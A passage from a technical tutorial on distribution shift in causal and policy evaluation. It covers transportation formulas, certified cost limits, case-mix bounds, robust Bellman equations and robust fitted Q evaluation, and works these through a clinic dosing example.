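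Their algorithm finds a formula for any graph that permits one and otherwise shows that none exists. In the simplest graph without a formula, a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome, and the outcome's mechanism may differ between the populations. They prove that no formula exists for this graph with two artificial models that match on all the available data, including the trial results. Under treatment in the new population, the outcome always occurs in one model and occurs half the time in the other. An analyst who believes such a graph has to return to worst-case bounds. The algorithm also takes the graph as given, so its answer can be wrong if the analyst is mistaken about what differs between the populations.

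### Covariates that only the log contains

The branch's files may contain less than the log. Zeng, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Generalization and Transportation*, let the log contain covariates $X$ while the new population records only a subset $V$. They first predict the outcome from $X$ for each treatment, then average these predictions over patients in the log with the same $V$, and finally average the results over the new population. For costs, the expected outcome if everyone there received treatment $a$ is

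$$\mathbb E_1\Big[\mathbb E_0\big[\mathbb E_0[C\mid X,A=a]\,\big|\,V\big]\Big].$$

The covariates $X$ must explain how the old doctors chose treatments, while $V$ must include enough information that outcomes under each treatment, given $V$, are the same in both populations. If the log records kidney function but the branch's data do not, the clinic can use it to correct for the doctors' choices but not for a higher share of kidney patients at the branch.

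Zeng and colleagues apply a doubly robust version to diet in pregnancy. Their log is a study of 10,083 women at eight US medical centres, and they use a national survey to represent the new population, all pregnant women in the United States. Of the study participants, 23% had more than a college education, compared with 10% of the national population. After the adjustment, they estimate that vegetable intake in the study's top fifth lowers the rate of preterm birth by 4.4 percentage points but raises the rate of gestational diabetes by 2.4 points. They doubt the second result because the survey lacks body mass index, which may change the effect of diet, and because many of the vegetables may have been fried potatoes.

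Recording more covariates makes stable outcomes more plausible but makes estimation harder. Zeng and colleagues prove a lower limit on the worst-case error of any estimator when both populations record the same $d$ covariates. Let $s$ be the average smoothness of the outcome and weight functions, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. If $s<d/4$, the error cannot shrink faster than $n^{-1/(1+d/(4s))}$. With 20 covariates, $s=2$ and 10,000 records, this rate gives 0.07, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The clinic can do better than this limit only if it knows more about the functions, for example that few of the covariates matter.

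### What outcome shift and missing overlap do to the estimate

In *A Framework for Generalization and Transportation of Causal Estimates under Covariate Shift*, Lal, Zheng and Ejdemyr (2023) attribute the error from applying a trial's average result elsewhere to three causes: different covariates, missing overlap and changed effects. Reweighting removes only the error due to different covariates. In their simulations, with ten covariates and 500 repetitions, reweighted estimates consistently beat the unadjusted average, and the doubly robust version did best. They note, however, that no analysis of the two datasets can test whether outcomes are stable. In their work at Netflix, they consider stability more believable for a change in video compression than for a new recommendation algorithm, because covariates may not capture people's tastes.

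If an outcome shift changes the expected cost of each action in each context by at most $\delta$, the policy's cost at the branch can be up to $\delta$ higher than the reweighted value. At the second branch, where the upper bound is 8.2%, the expected cost could rise by 1.8 percentage points in every context without exceeding the limit. The clinic can ask its doctors whether a rise of that size is plausible, which is easier to answer than a question about KL divergence.

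Zeng and colleagues use the same kind of limit for treatment effects. The shift can raise the outcome under one treatment and lower it under the other, so it can change the effect by twice its size. A shift of 1.2 points could therefore reduce the 2.4-point effect of vegetables on gestational diabetes to zero. The 95% confidence interval, from 1.9 to 2.9 points, does not account for this shift.

Missing overlap can also make the estimate too low when the log lacks a kind of patient, as it did when the log lacked a dose. Suppose 75% of the second branch's patients are routine cases, 20% are unusual cases and 5% are pregnant, but the old clinic referred all pregnant patients elsewhere. The weighted average is $0.75\times3\%+0.20\times23\%=6.85\%$, normalising the weights gives 7.2%, and an outcome model would extrapolate from patients who were not pregnant. Counting all pregnant patients as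 harmed gives 11.85%, which is over the limit. Before any allowance for sampling error, the rule stays within the limit only if it harms at most 63% of the pregnant patients. If the doctors are sure of a much lower figure, the clinic can use it in the bound, but the bound then depends on their judgement for that 5%.

Thin overlap causes a milder version of the problem. In the pregnancy study, Zeng and colleagues set a 1% minimum on each woman's estimated probability of belonging to the study, so that a few women would not dominate the result. With a doubly robust estimator, such a minimum makes the result depend more on the outcome model for the patients the log covers worst.

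### Certified limits with imperfect weights

Even with full overlap, the estimated weights will be somewhat wrong. *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data* (Ek and Zachariah, 2023) lets the analyst bound the error. The method models the odds that a person with given covariates belongs to the new population rather than the trial. It assumes that the true odds, which may also depend on unrecorded factors, differ from the modeled odds by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ in either direction. The analyst must choose $\Gamma$ large enough to cover the combined effect of unrecorded factors, a badly chosen model and estimation error.

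The method bounds the cost of one future patient, not the average cost. For a chosen $\alpha$, it finds a limit that the patient's cost will not exceed with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Repeating this for many values of $\alpha$ produces a limit curve. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each trial patient, multiply the model's odds by the policy weight $w$. Dividing the result by $\Gamma$ gives a low weight $\underline W_i$, and multiplying it by $\Gamma$ gives a high weight $\overline W_i$.
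2. Split the trial data. From one part, take a high quantile $\overline w_\beta$ of the high weights, which bounds the future patient's own weight with probability $1-\beta$.
3. In the other part, give low weights to patients whose costs are at most $\ell$ and high weights to the rest. The cautious estimate of the share of costs up to $\ell$ is

$$\hat F(\ell)=\frac{\sum_i\underline W_i\,\mathbf 1(C_i\le\ell)}{\sum_i\big[\underline W_i\,\mathbf 1(C_i\le\ell)+\overline W_i\,\mathbf 1(C_i>\ell)\big]+\overline w_\beta}.$$

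4. Find the smallest $\ell$ at which this share reaches $(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)$, and choose the $\beta$ that gives the lowest limit.

Ek and Zachariah prove that the limit is valid for any sample size if $\Gamma$ is large enough. When few trial patients resemble the new population, the weights become large and the limit moves towards the maximum possible cost, which makes it uninformative. Ordinary weighting might be too optimistic in the same situation.

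They checked this in simulations with 2,000 covariate records from a new population and 1,000 trial patients, using half of the patients to train the odds model. In one new population that also differed from the trial in an unrecorded factor, the ordinary weighted estimate and the curve for $\Gamma=1$ understated the costs, while the curve for $\Gamma=2$ was valid and somewhat conservative.

They choose $\Gamma$ by removing recorded covariates one at a time and measuring how much the odds change. They tried this on US health survey data from 1,107 people, split into an artificial trial and a new population that differed in age, sex, income and smoking history. The action was eating little or much seafood, the cost was the level of mercury in the blood, and a model fitted to the survey generated the outcomes. Removing age, income or education changed the odds by a factor of less than 2, so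 they consider values of $\Gamma$ from 1.5 to 2 credible. Under low seafood consumption, they could certify with 90% probability that a person's mercury level would be below 8 micrograms per litre, a guidance limit for women of childbearing age. This choice of $\Gamma$ is reasonable only if no unrecorded factor matters more than the recorded ones, which cannot be checked from the data.

A limit on one patient's cost gives the clinic a weaker guarantee than a limit on the average cost. Suppose the clinic sets $\alpha=0.1$ and deploys the rule only when the limit is zero, meaning no harm. The probability that the rule passes this test and then harms the next patient is at most 10%. As with other certificates, this does not cap the harm rate among rules that pass.

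For the average cost, the clinic can apply the ratio-bound formula to the reweighted log, with $\Gamma$ in place of $\Lambda$. If the estimated weights average 1, the worst-case harm rate at the second branch is $\Gamma\times7\%$. Ignoring sampling error, the rule passes for $\Gamma$ up to about 1.43 and fails at 1.5. Covariates from the new population give the uncertainty set a better centre, but the set still needs a radius to cover error in the weights.

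### When only shares or averages are known

Sometimes the clinic has no individual files from the branch, only the shares of certain groups. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) calls a change in the distribution of a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, demographic shift. *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Buchner, Schutte and colleagues) describes Shifty, a family of algorithms that train models to satisfy fairness constraints with high confidence after such a shift. Its developers claim that, given enough training data, the guarantee does not reduce the models' performance.

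A cost limit allows a simple version of such a guarantee. The clinic computes an upper bound on the harm rate in each group, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with high probability. If it knows each group's share exactly, it takes the weighted average of these bounds. If it knows only an interval for each share, it gives every group its lowest share, assigns the remainder to the groups with the highest bounds, up to their highest shares, and then takes the weighted average.

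With 10,000 logged cases and 97.5% confidence for each group, the bounds are 3.8% for routine patients and 28.8% for unusual ones. If unusual cases will make up between 10% and 20% of the branch, the overall bound is 8.8% and the rule passes. If they could reach 30%, the bound is 11.3% and the rule fails, even though the estimated harm rate at that mix is 9%. Both results assume that patients within each group are the same as before. Barrainkua and colleagues note that most real shifts combine several kinds of change. The earlier example of kidney disease among unusual patients would break this assumption without changing either group's share.

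An average contains less information than shares do. If the branch reports only that its patients have an average of 0.875 other illnesses, many mixes of patients would fit. Following the principle of minimum discriminating information, we can choose the mix with the smallest KL divergence from the log. By the same argument as for the worst case in a KL set, this mix is an exponential tilt of the log, with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda h(x)}$, where $h(x)$ is the number of other illnesses and $\lambda$ is set so that the average matches the reported one. Suppose 60% of patients in the log have no other illnesses, 30% have one and 10% have two, for an average of 0.5, and their harm rates are 2%, 5% and 23%. Matching the branch's average then requires doubling the weight for each extra illness. The three shares become 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, and the estimated harm rate is 8.4%.

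Lal and colleagues' doubly robust estimator needs individual covariates, so they offer weights of this kind for cases where only summary statistics are available. The weights give the right answer if the expected cost is a linear function of the reported averages, because every mix with those averages has the same expected cost. The clinic's harm rate is far from linear, since it jumps from 5% to 23% with the second illness. Mixes with an average of 0.875 can have harm rates from 4.6% to 11.2%, so we cannot conclude from the 8.4% that the branch is within the limit.

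The clinic can build an uncertainty set around the tilted mix $P^\star$ and keep the average fixed. For any mix $P$ with the reported average,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^\star)+\mathrm{KL}(P^\star\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $P_0$ is the old mix. The last term is 0.137 here, so a set of radius 0.137 around the log contains only one mix with the right average, and a larger set spends just the remainder of its radius on mixes around $P^\star$. With a radius of 0.02 around $P^\star$, the worst-case harm rate is 9.1%. The reported average supports the choice of centre, but it provides no evidence that 0.02 is large enough.

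## Worst-case costs over many steps: the robust Bellman equation

So far the clinic's dosing rule has made one decision per patient. Suppose it now sets a dose every day, and each dose affects the patient's condition the next day. A change in the environment can then alter the transition probabilities in every state. Finding the worst-case probabilities for all states at once is difficult because the expected total cost depends on their products along each possible course of treatment. The robust Bellman equation splits this problem into many small ones that the one-step formulas can solve.

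### From the ordinary equation to the worst case

Let $V(s)$ be the target policy's expected discounted cost from state $s$ onward. In a known environment $P$, it satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

which adds today's cost to the discounted cost from tomorrow onward. The robust version gives each state and action its own uncertainty set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ of next-state distributions, and takes the worst one:

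$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Any of the earlier sets can serve as $\mathcal U(s,a)$, with the nominal transition probabilities at its centre. The right-hand side defines the robust Bellman operator $\mathcal T$, which turns a guess at $V$ into a new guess. Computing the new value for one state is called a backup. If treatment ends on a fixed day, the analyst can set $\gamma=1$, start with $V=0$ after the last day and work backwards. The equation keeps $c(s,a)$ fixed, but the analyst can model harm as a state that patients enter, so that a higher harm rate is a change in the transitions.

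*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes from November 2026, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The model with a separate set for each state and action took its present form in two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem later named and analysed a more general version with one set per state.

### One backup by hand

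Suppose a patient who starts treatment will, by the next day, have recovered, developed a complication or come to harm, with nominal probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Harm has a cost of 1. A recovered patient faces no further risk, and a patient with a complication has a worst-case 30% chance of later harm, so the next-state costs are 0, 0.3 and 1. The first day has no cost and there is no discounting, so the backup is the worst-case average of these three costs.

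| Set | Recovered | Complication | Harmed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.044 |
| Ratio bound, $\Lambda=2$ | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.088 |
| Ratio bound, $\Lambda=8$ | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.352 |
| Total variation, $r=0.05$ | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.094 |

Under the ratio bound, both bad outcomes become $\Lambda$ times as likely, so the cost is $\Lambda$ times the nominal one. Under total variation with $r=0.05$, 5% of patients go straight to harm instead of recovering, and the probability of complications stays the same. The sets $\Lambda=2$ and $r=0.05$ therefore describe quite different deteriorations, even though their costs are similar. The row for $\Lambda=8$ is hard to believe because 64% of patients would develop complications after one day.

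The unrestricted total variation set includes medically impossible transitions. For example, it allows a patient who has recovered and gone home to be harmed by a drug they no longer take. The analyst can rule out such transitions by listing the possible next states for each state and action, using medical knowledge rather than the log.

The next-state costs must also be worst cases. If 30% were only the nominal chance of harm after a complication, $\Lambda=2$ would raise it to 60%, and the first-day backup would give $2\times(0.08\times0.6+0.02)=13.6\%$. Using the nominal 30% in the backup would give 8.8% and wrongly make the rule appear to meet the 10% limit.

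### Why repeated backups converge

When treatment has no fixed end, there is no last day to start from, and $V$ appears on both sides of the equation. The analyst starts with a guess and applies $\mathcal T$ repeatedly. This works because $\mathcal T$ is a contraction. Take two guesses that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. Any next-state distribution gives them averages that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so their worst cases also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, even if different distributions attain them. Discounting then shrinks the gap to $\gamma\varepsilon$. In symbols,

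$$\max_s|\mathcal T V(s)-\mathcal T V'(s)|\le\gamma\max_s|V(s)-V'(s)| .$$

It follows that the equation has exactly one solution and that each round of backups multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$.

For a certificate, it is safer to start from $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible total, in every state than to start from zero. The guesses then fall towards the solution and never go below it, so every one of them is a valid upper bound. If costs cannot be negative and the analyst starts from zero, the guesses rise towards the solution, and stopping early gives a worst-case cost that is too low. With $\gamma=0.9$ and daily costs between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 10, and 66 rounds from there bring the error below 0.01. The analyst can also stop when no state changes by more than 0.001 in a round, since the error is then at most $0.001/(1-0.9)=0.01$.

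### Why one state at a time is enough

The backups choose the worst next-state distribution separately for each state and action, but the certificate must bound the cost over whole environments in the set. If the set is rectangular, the backups give the same worst-case cost as a search over whole environments. The proof has two parts.

First, the policy's cost is at most $V$ in every environment in the set. For any such environment $P$, the ordinary backup of $V$ is at most the robust backup, which equals $V$. Repeating the ordinary backup never raises the values, and they converge to the policy's cost under $P$, so that cost is at most $V$.

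Second, the policy's cost is exactly $V$ in some allowed environment. Combining the worst next-state distributions for every state and action gives one environment, $P^*$. An ordinary Bellman backup under $P^*$ leaves $V$ unchanged, so $V$ is the policy's cost there. This step needs rectangularity, which guarantees that $P^*$ belongs to the set of allowed environments. Without rectangularity, $V$ is still an upper bound, but possibly no allowed environment reaches it.

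*Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the same result as a planning problem for an imaginary opponent, usually called nature. The states are the same, nature's actions are the allowed transition probabilities, and it tries to make the policy do as badly as possible. Just as an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, $P^*$ is worst from every starting state. The clinic can therefore compute $V$ once and average it over the patients admitted at each branch. If it doesn't know a branch's admissions, it can apply the earlier case-mix bound with $V$ as the cost of each kind of patient.

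### How much may one transition depend on another?

With a separate set for each state and action, nature can in effect wait to see both before choosing the transition probabilities. A state-only set, also called s-rectangular, makes nature choose the probabilities for all actions in a state together, before the policy picks one. The maximum then moves outside the sum over actions:

$$V(s)=\max_{(p_a)\in\mathcal U(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_a(s')V(s')\Big].$$

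Suppose two doses each harm 5% of patients in some state, and the clinic believes the two harm rates can rise by at most ten percentage points in total. If the policy chooses each dose half the time, the worst average harm rate is 10%. Separate sets for each dose would let both rates rise by the full ten points, which gives 15%. If the policy always gives the same dose, the whole rise can fall on that dose, so the worst rate is 15% under either assumption. The distinction therefore matters for certifying a fixed policy only if the policy randomises.

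A coupled set links the transitions in different states. Suppose the nurses at a branch divide their time between monitoring new patients and treating complications, and let $\theta$ be the share they spend on treatment. A new patient develops a complication with probability $0.1(1+\theta)$, and a complication leads to harm with probability $0.3(2-\theta)$. No other path leads to harm, so the harm rate is

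$$0.03\,(1+\theta)(2-\theta).$$

The probability of harm is 6% at either extreme and peaks at 6.75% when the nurses split their time equally. A rectangular set with the same ranges also allows the highest complication rate, 20%, to occur with the highest harm rate after a complication, 60%, which gives 12%. The nurses would have to neglect both jobs at once, which the clinic's staffing makes impossible. With a limit of 10%, the clinic would reject the rule because of an environment that cannot occur.

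The example also shows why coupled sets are harder to search. In a rectangular set, some worst environment always lies at a corner, where each next-state distribution is extreme. Here the worst environment lies between the extremes, because the cost is a product of two probabilities and one falls as the other rises.

### Fixed or changing transitions

The coupled bound of 6.75% assumes that $\theta$ stays the same throughout a patient's treatment. If the nurses concentrate on treatment the first day and monitoring the second, a patient can get too little attention both times, and the harm rate is 12% again. The clinic can use the coupled bound only if it has reason to think staffing will be stable.

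*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves a general version of this. If nature can choose new transitions at every step after seeing the current state, a stationary policy's worst-case cost is the same over the original uncertainty set as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Constraints linking the transitions of different states therefore don't affect the worst-case cost. If nature also sees the action before choosing, constraints linking different actions don't affect the cost either.

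Links can become much less effective at limiting the worst-case cost, even when nature must choose before seeing the current state. In an example from the notes, restated for costs, there are two states, and each change of state costs 1. Nature may send the system to the first state, send it to the second, or mix the two options with fixed probabilities. With $\gamma=0.9$, the worst fixed mixture costs about 5.0. Alternating between the first two options makes the system change state at every step and costs 10.

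For rectangular sets with discounting and no final day, a stationary policy has the same worst-case cost whether the transitions are fixed or change over time. There are always infinitely many steps left, so $V$ is the same every day, and the same transitions remain the worst. A rectangular certificate therefore covers seasonal changes without a higher bound, as long as each season's transitions are in the set. With a fixed last day, $V$ depends on how many days remain, so the worst transitions may differ from day to day. Backward induction allows for these changes, so its bound may be higher than the cost in the worst fixed environment.

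*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) treats the transition probabilities and rewards as random. Its uncertainty set is a family of distributions over them, independent across states. The family can combine knowledge of averages and spread with a limit on the distance from observed data. The paper shows that solving a series of one-stage convex problems then yields a robust policy. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, if new transition probabilities are drawn independently at every step, only their averages matter, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP.

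The reduction fails when the same draw persists across steps. Suppose that in half of all weeks the complication rate is 5% and the harm rate after a complication is 15%, while in the other half they are 15% and 45%. Multiplying the average rates, 10% and 30%, gives a harm rate of 3%. But if each patient's whole treatment falls within one week, the true rate is 3.75%, because both risks are high in the same weeks.

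### What can be computed

For rectangular sets, each round of backups requires solving one small problem per state and action, and the number of rounds depends mainly on $\gamma$. The sets don't need to be convex. A clinic with records from five branches could let $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contain just the five observed next-state distributions. The maximum is then the largest of five averages. But these sets would allow one branch's complication rate to be combined with another's harm rate, even if no branch has both.

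Repeated backups can approximate the worst case as accurately as the analyst wants, but computing it exactly and quickly was an open problem until recently. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) solves it for sets in which each next-state probability may differ from its nominal value by at most $\delta$. The proof covers both a fixed policy and the search for the best one. For a fixed policy, the algorithm works as follows.

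1. Choose any environment in the set and compute the policy's exact cost from each state by solving a system of linear equations.
2. In each state, sort the possible next states by cost. Move probability from the cheapest to the costliest until the limits of the set allow no further increase.
3. Repeat with the new environment until nothing changes.

In the backup above, $\delta=0.05$ moves five percentage points of probability from recovery to harm and gives 0.094, the same value as total variation. With more next states, the set can be much larger than the total-variation set, because several bad outcomes can each gain five points.

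Asadi and colleagues prove that for a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, the number of arithmetic operations grows at most polynomially with the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. A 2021 paper had claimed a polynomial-time bound without proof, based on a result about two-player games. Asadi and colleagues point out that the known translation into such a game needs a separate action for every corner of the uncertainty set, which can have exponentially many corners. Their theorem does not guarantee fast computation as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An approximation from above is usually good enough for a certificate, so the result is more important for theory than for clinical use.

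Evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard over a general convex set, which can couple the states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, the policy has only one action, and transitions may follow only the roads. The set couples the states by also requiring the probabilities into each state to sum to 1, as the probabilities out of it always do.

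Let every state cost 1 per step except the starting state, which costs 0. Nature then raises the cost by keeping the system away from the start. The coupling limits the average time between visits to the start to $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of states. With discounting, the cost is highest when every return takes exactly $n$ steps, which is possible only if there is a round trip that visits every state once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. A method that efficiently computed the worst-case cost in every case would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem efficiently, which no known method does.

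This hardness result applies to coupled sets in general, but many specific ones are easy to handle. If the clinic treats its five branches as five whole environments, it can compute the policy's cost in each and take the highest. The nursing example is also easy because it has only one unknown number. The notes also mention tractable cases of "r-rectangular" sets, in which a limited number of shared factors drive the transitions in all states and can vary independently.

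When the clinic cannot compute the exact worst case, it can still bound it from both sides. The rectangular set that contains the coupled one gives an upper bound, and the rule passes if this bound is below the limit. Any single environment in the coupled set gives a lower bound, so the rule fails if a search finds an environment whose lower bound is above the limit. In the nursing example, the upper bound is 12%, and trying $\theta=0$ gives a lower bound of 6%. The limit of 10% lies between them, so the clinic would have to examine the coupled set more closely before deciding.

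## Robust fitted Q evaluation from logged transitions

The robust Bellman equation requires the nominal transition probabilities, but the clinic has only a log of transitions: a patient's state $s$, the dose $a$, the cost and the next day's state $s'$. With a handful of states, the clinic could count how often each transition occurred. If the state includes age, blood pressure and a dozen laboratory values, almost no state occurs twice. Each logged state and dose then has a single recorded next state, which is not enough to identify the costliest third of the possible next states. Fitted Q evaluation handles this by using regression to pool data from similar patients.

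### Ordinary fitted Q evaluation

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy $\pi$ from the next step on. Averaging over the policy's actions gives $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q(s,a)$. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced fitted Q evaluation to estimate both the main objective and the constraint costs of a policy from logged data. The analyst starts with $\hat V=0$, computes $c+\gamma\hat V(s')$ for every logged transition, and regresses the results on $(s,a)$. The fitted function is the new $\hat Q$, its average over the policy's actions is the new $\hat V$, and the procedure repeats. After $k$ rounds, $\hat Q$ predicts $k$ days of discounted costs. Each round can use any standard regression method, and the procedure avoids the long products of policy ratios that make importance weighting unreliable.

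### The robust algorithm

Bennett and colleagues adapt this method to the ratio bound on transition probabilities, with a $\Lambda$ that may differ between states and actions. The ratio-bound formula gives the worst-case cost from the next step onward as a mixture of the mean of $V(s')$ and its average over the costliest fraction $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of next states. The algorithm estimates the mean directly by regression. To estimate the tail average, it first needs a threshold that separates the costliest next states from the rest. Restated for costs, the algorithm works as follows.

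1. Set $\hat V=0$. Divide the log into $M$ batches, one for each round, and split each batch in half.
2. On the first half, use quantile regression to estimate $\hat b(s,a)$, the value that $\hat V(s')$ exceeds with probability $1/(1+\Lambda)$.
3. For each transition in the second half, compute the pseudo-outcome

$$\hat y=c+\gamma\Big[\frac1\Lambda\hat V(s')+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\Big(\hat b(s,a)+(1+\Lambda)\big(\hat V(s')-\hat b(s,a)\big)_+\Big)\Big].$$

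4. Regress $\hat y$ on $(s,a)$ to get a new $\hat Q$, and average it over the policy's actions to get a new $\hat V$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next batch.

We can check this on the backup from the previous section, where the next-state costs were 0, 0.3 and 1, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. For $\Lambda=2$ the threshold for the costliest third is 0, because only 10% of patients have any further cost. The pseudo-outcomes are then 0, 0.6 and 2, and their average is $0.08\times0.6+0.02\times2=8.8\%$, as before. A single pseudo-outcome can exceed the highest possible cost, as the 2 does here, because it includes that transition's extra weight in the worst environment. Only the average has to lie within the range of possible costs.

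The threshold appears twice in the pseudo-outcome to limit the error caused by estimating it badly. Suppose the next-state cost is uniform between 0 and 0.6 and $\Lambda=2$. The correct threshold is then 0.4 and the worst-case cost is 40%. If the quantile regression returns 0.45 instead, the pseudo-outcomes average 40.3%. A simpler version, which multiplies every cost above the threshold by $1+\Lambda$ and sets the rest to zero, would give 34.7%, about five points too low. In the algorithm's version, the correct threshold minimises the average, so a small error in the threshold raises the average only to second order.

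Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, had used the same correction and measured its effect in a simulation with 25 features, 5,000 observations and four time steps. At $\Lambda=2$, the mean squared error of the estimated value was 0.41 with the correction and 0.69 without it. At $\Lambda=15$, it was 2.7 with the correction and 433 without it.

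The second-order property holds only if next-state costs vary continuously around the threshold. In the three-outcome example they do not, and using a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0 raises the result from 8.8% to 12.3%. The higher figure is still a valid upper bound, but the clinic would reject the rule because of it.

### The error bound and its conditions

Bennett and colleagues multiply the discounted total by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into an average per step. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, so does this average. They prove that, with high probability, the error of the estimated worst-case average is at most a constant times

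$$\gamma^M+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_n+e_b^2\Big).$$

The first term comes from stopping after $M$ rounds. With $\gamma=0.95$, the term falls below 0.01 after 90 rounds. If each round uses its own batch, a log of 20,000 transitions provides about 220 per round. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's theory also requires separate data for different stages, but they reused the data in their experiments to avoid wasting any.

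The term $\varepsilon_n$ measures the regression error with $n$ transitions. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for a model with a fixed number of parameters and more slowly, for example like $n^{-1/4}$, for very flexible models. The largest error in the thresholds, $e_b$, is squared in the bound, so if quantile regression converges like $n^{-1/4}$, its contribution still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

The bound assumes completeness, which means that the regression can represent the robust backup of every $\hat Q$ it can produce. Without completeness, the repeated fitting can diverge or converge to a wrong answer. A model that satisfies this condition for ordinary evaluation may violate it for robust evaluation. In Bruns-Smith and Zhou's simulation, the mean of the next state was linear in the current state, so a linear model was correct at $\Lambda=1$. The spread of the next state also depended on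 the current state, which made the tail average nonlinear and the linear model wrong for every larger $\Lambda$. Bennett and colleagues show that if completeness holds only approximately, the misfit adds to $\varepsilon_n$ in the bound. Unlike the earlier proofs, theirs does not need completeness for every possible threshold function.

The coverage constant $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the target policy visits a state-action pair in the worst environment to how often that pair appears in the log. If the worst environment leads patients into states that the log lacks, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. This can happen even though the ratio bound excludes transitions that are impossible in the nominal environment, because the old rule may never have brought a patient to a state that the new rule reaches easily.

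### Why a log from the target policy is still off-distribution

Suppose the clinic has already used the new rule for a year and wants to certify that it will stay within the cost limit next year. Ordinary evaluation is easy here because every policy ratio is 1, so the average logged cost estimates the nominal cost. Robust evaluation also has to estimate the worst-case cost over the environments the clinic might face.

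In the example, 8% of the clinic's patients develop a complication on the first day, but in the worst environment with $\Lambda=2$, 16% do. Patients who go through two such unlikely transitions in a row are four times as common there as in the log. Only 80 of 1,000 logged patients show what happens after a complication, and the worst-case cost depends mostly on them. Even though the log was collected under the policy being evaluated, its mix of states differs from the worst environment's, and the difference grows with each further transition of this kind.

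### The worst-case visitation ratio

The worst-case visitation ratio $\omega(s,a)$ corrects for this mismatch. It is the share of discounted time that the target policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$ in the worst environment, divided by the share of the log with that state and action. In the example, if the log came from the new rule, a logged complication on the second day of treatment counts twice as much as a logged first day. If the log came from the old rule, and that rule led to complications half as often as the new one, the logged complication counts four times as much.

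To estimate $\omega$, the analyst needs the worst transitions. These follow from the thresholds: a transition gets the weight $u=\Lambda$ if $V(s')$ is above $b(s,a)$ and $u=1/\Lambda$ if it is below. (When many next states lie exactly on the threshold, as recovery does in the three-outcome example, they get a weight in between.) The ratio then satisfies, for every function $f$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\omega(s,a)\,\{f(s,a)-\gamma\,u(s,a,s')\,f(s',\pi)\}\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[f(s_1,\pi)\big],$$

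where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the policy's actions and $s_1$ is a starting state. This is bookkeeping. If $f$ is 1 for one group of states and 0 elsewhere, the equation requires visits to the group to equal the patients who start there plus those who arrive from other states.

No model can satisfy the equation for every $f$ on a finite log. Bennett and colleagues therefore train two models against each other. The first estimates $\omega$, and the second is trained to find the $f$ that violates the equation most, with a penalty that keeps $f$ from growing too large. The theory requires that $\omega$ be bounded, that the first model be able to represent it, and that the second be rich enough to detect the first model's errors. Because the weights $u$ depend on the estimated thresholds and values, errors in those estimates cause proportional errors in $\hat\omega$, rather than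 squared ones. The average of the logged costs weighted by $\hat\omega$ estimates the worst case without using $\hat Q$ as a prediction, but this estimate is usually noisy.

### The orthogonal estimator and its interval

The main estimator of Bennett and colleagues combines the two approaches. For costs it is

$$\hat J=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[\hat V(s_1)\big]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat\omega(s_i,a_i)\,\big(\hat y_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big),$$

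where $\hat y_i$ is the pseudo-outcome computed from the final $\hat V$ and $\hat b$. The first term is the prediction of fitted Q evaluation. The second averages the errors that the regression still makes, giving most weight to the states that matter in the worst environment. As with the one-step doubly robust estimators, the analyst splits the log into parts and evaluates each part with models that were fitted on the others.

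Let $e_\omega$, $e_Q$ and $e_b$ be the errors of the three inputs. The estimator's error is of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}+e_\omega e_Q+e_Q^2+e_b^2 .$$

With 20,000 transitions, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.007, and if all three errors are 0.05, each of the other terms is 0.0025. Ordinary evaluation has no $e_Q^2$ term, and a perfect visitation ratio corrects for any error in $\hat Q$. Here $\hat Q$ also determines which next states belong to the tail, so a poor $\hat Q$ makes the estimate less accurate even when $\hat\omega$ is perfect.

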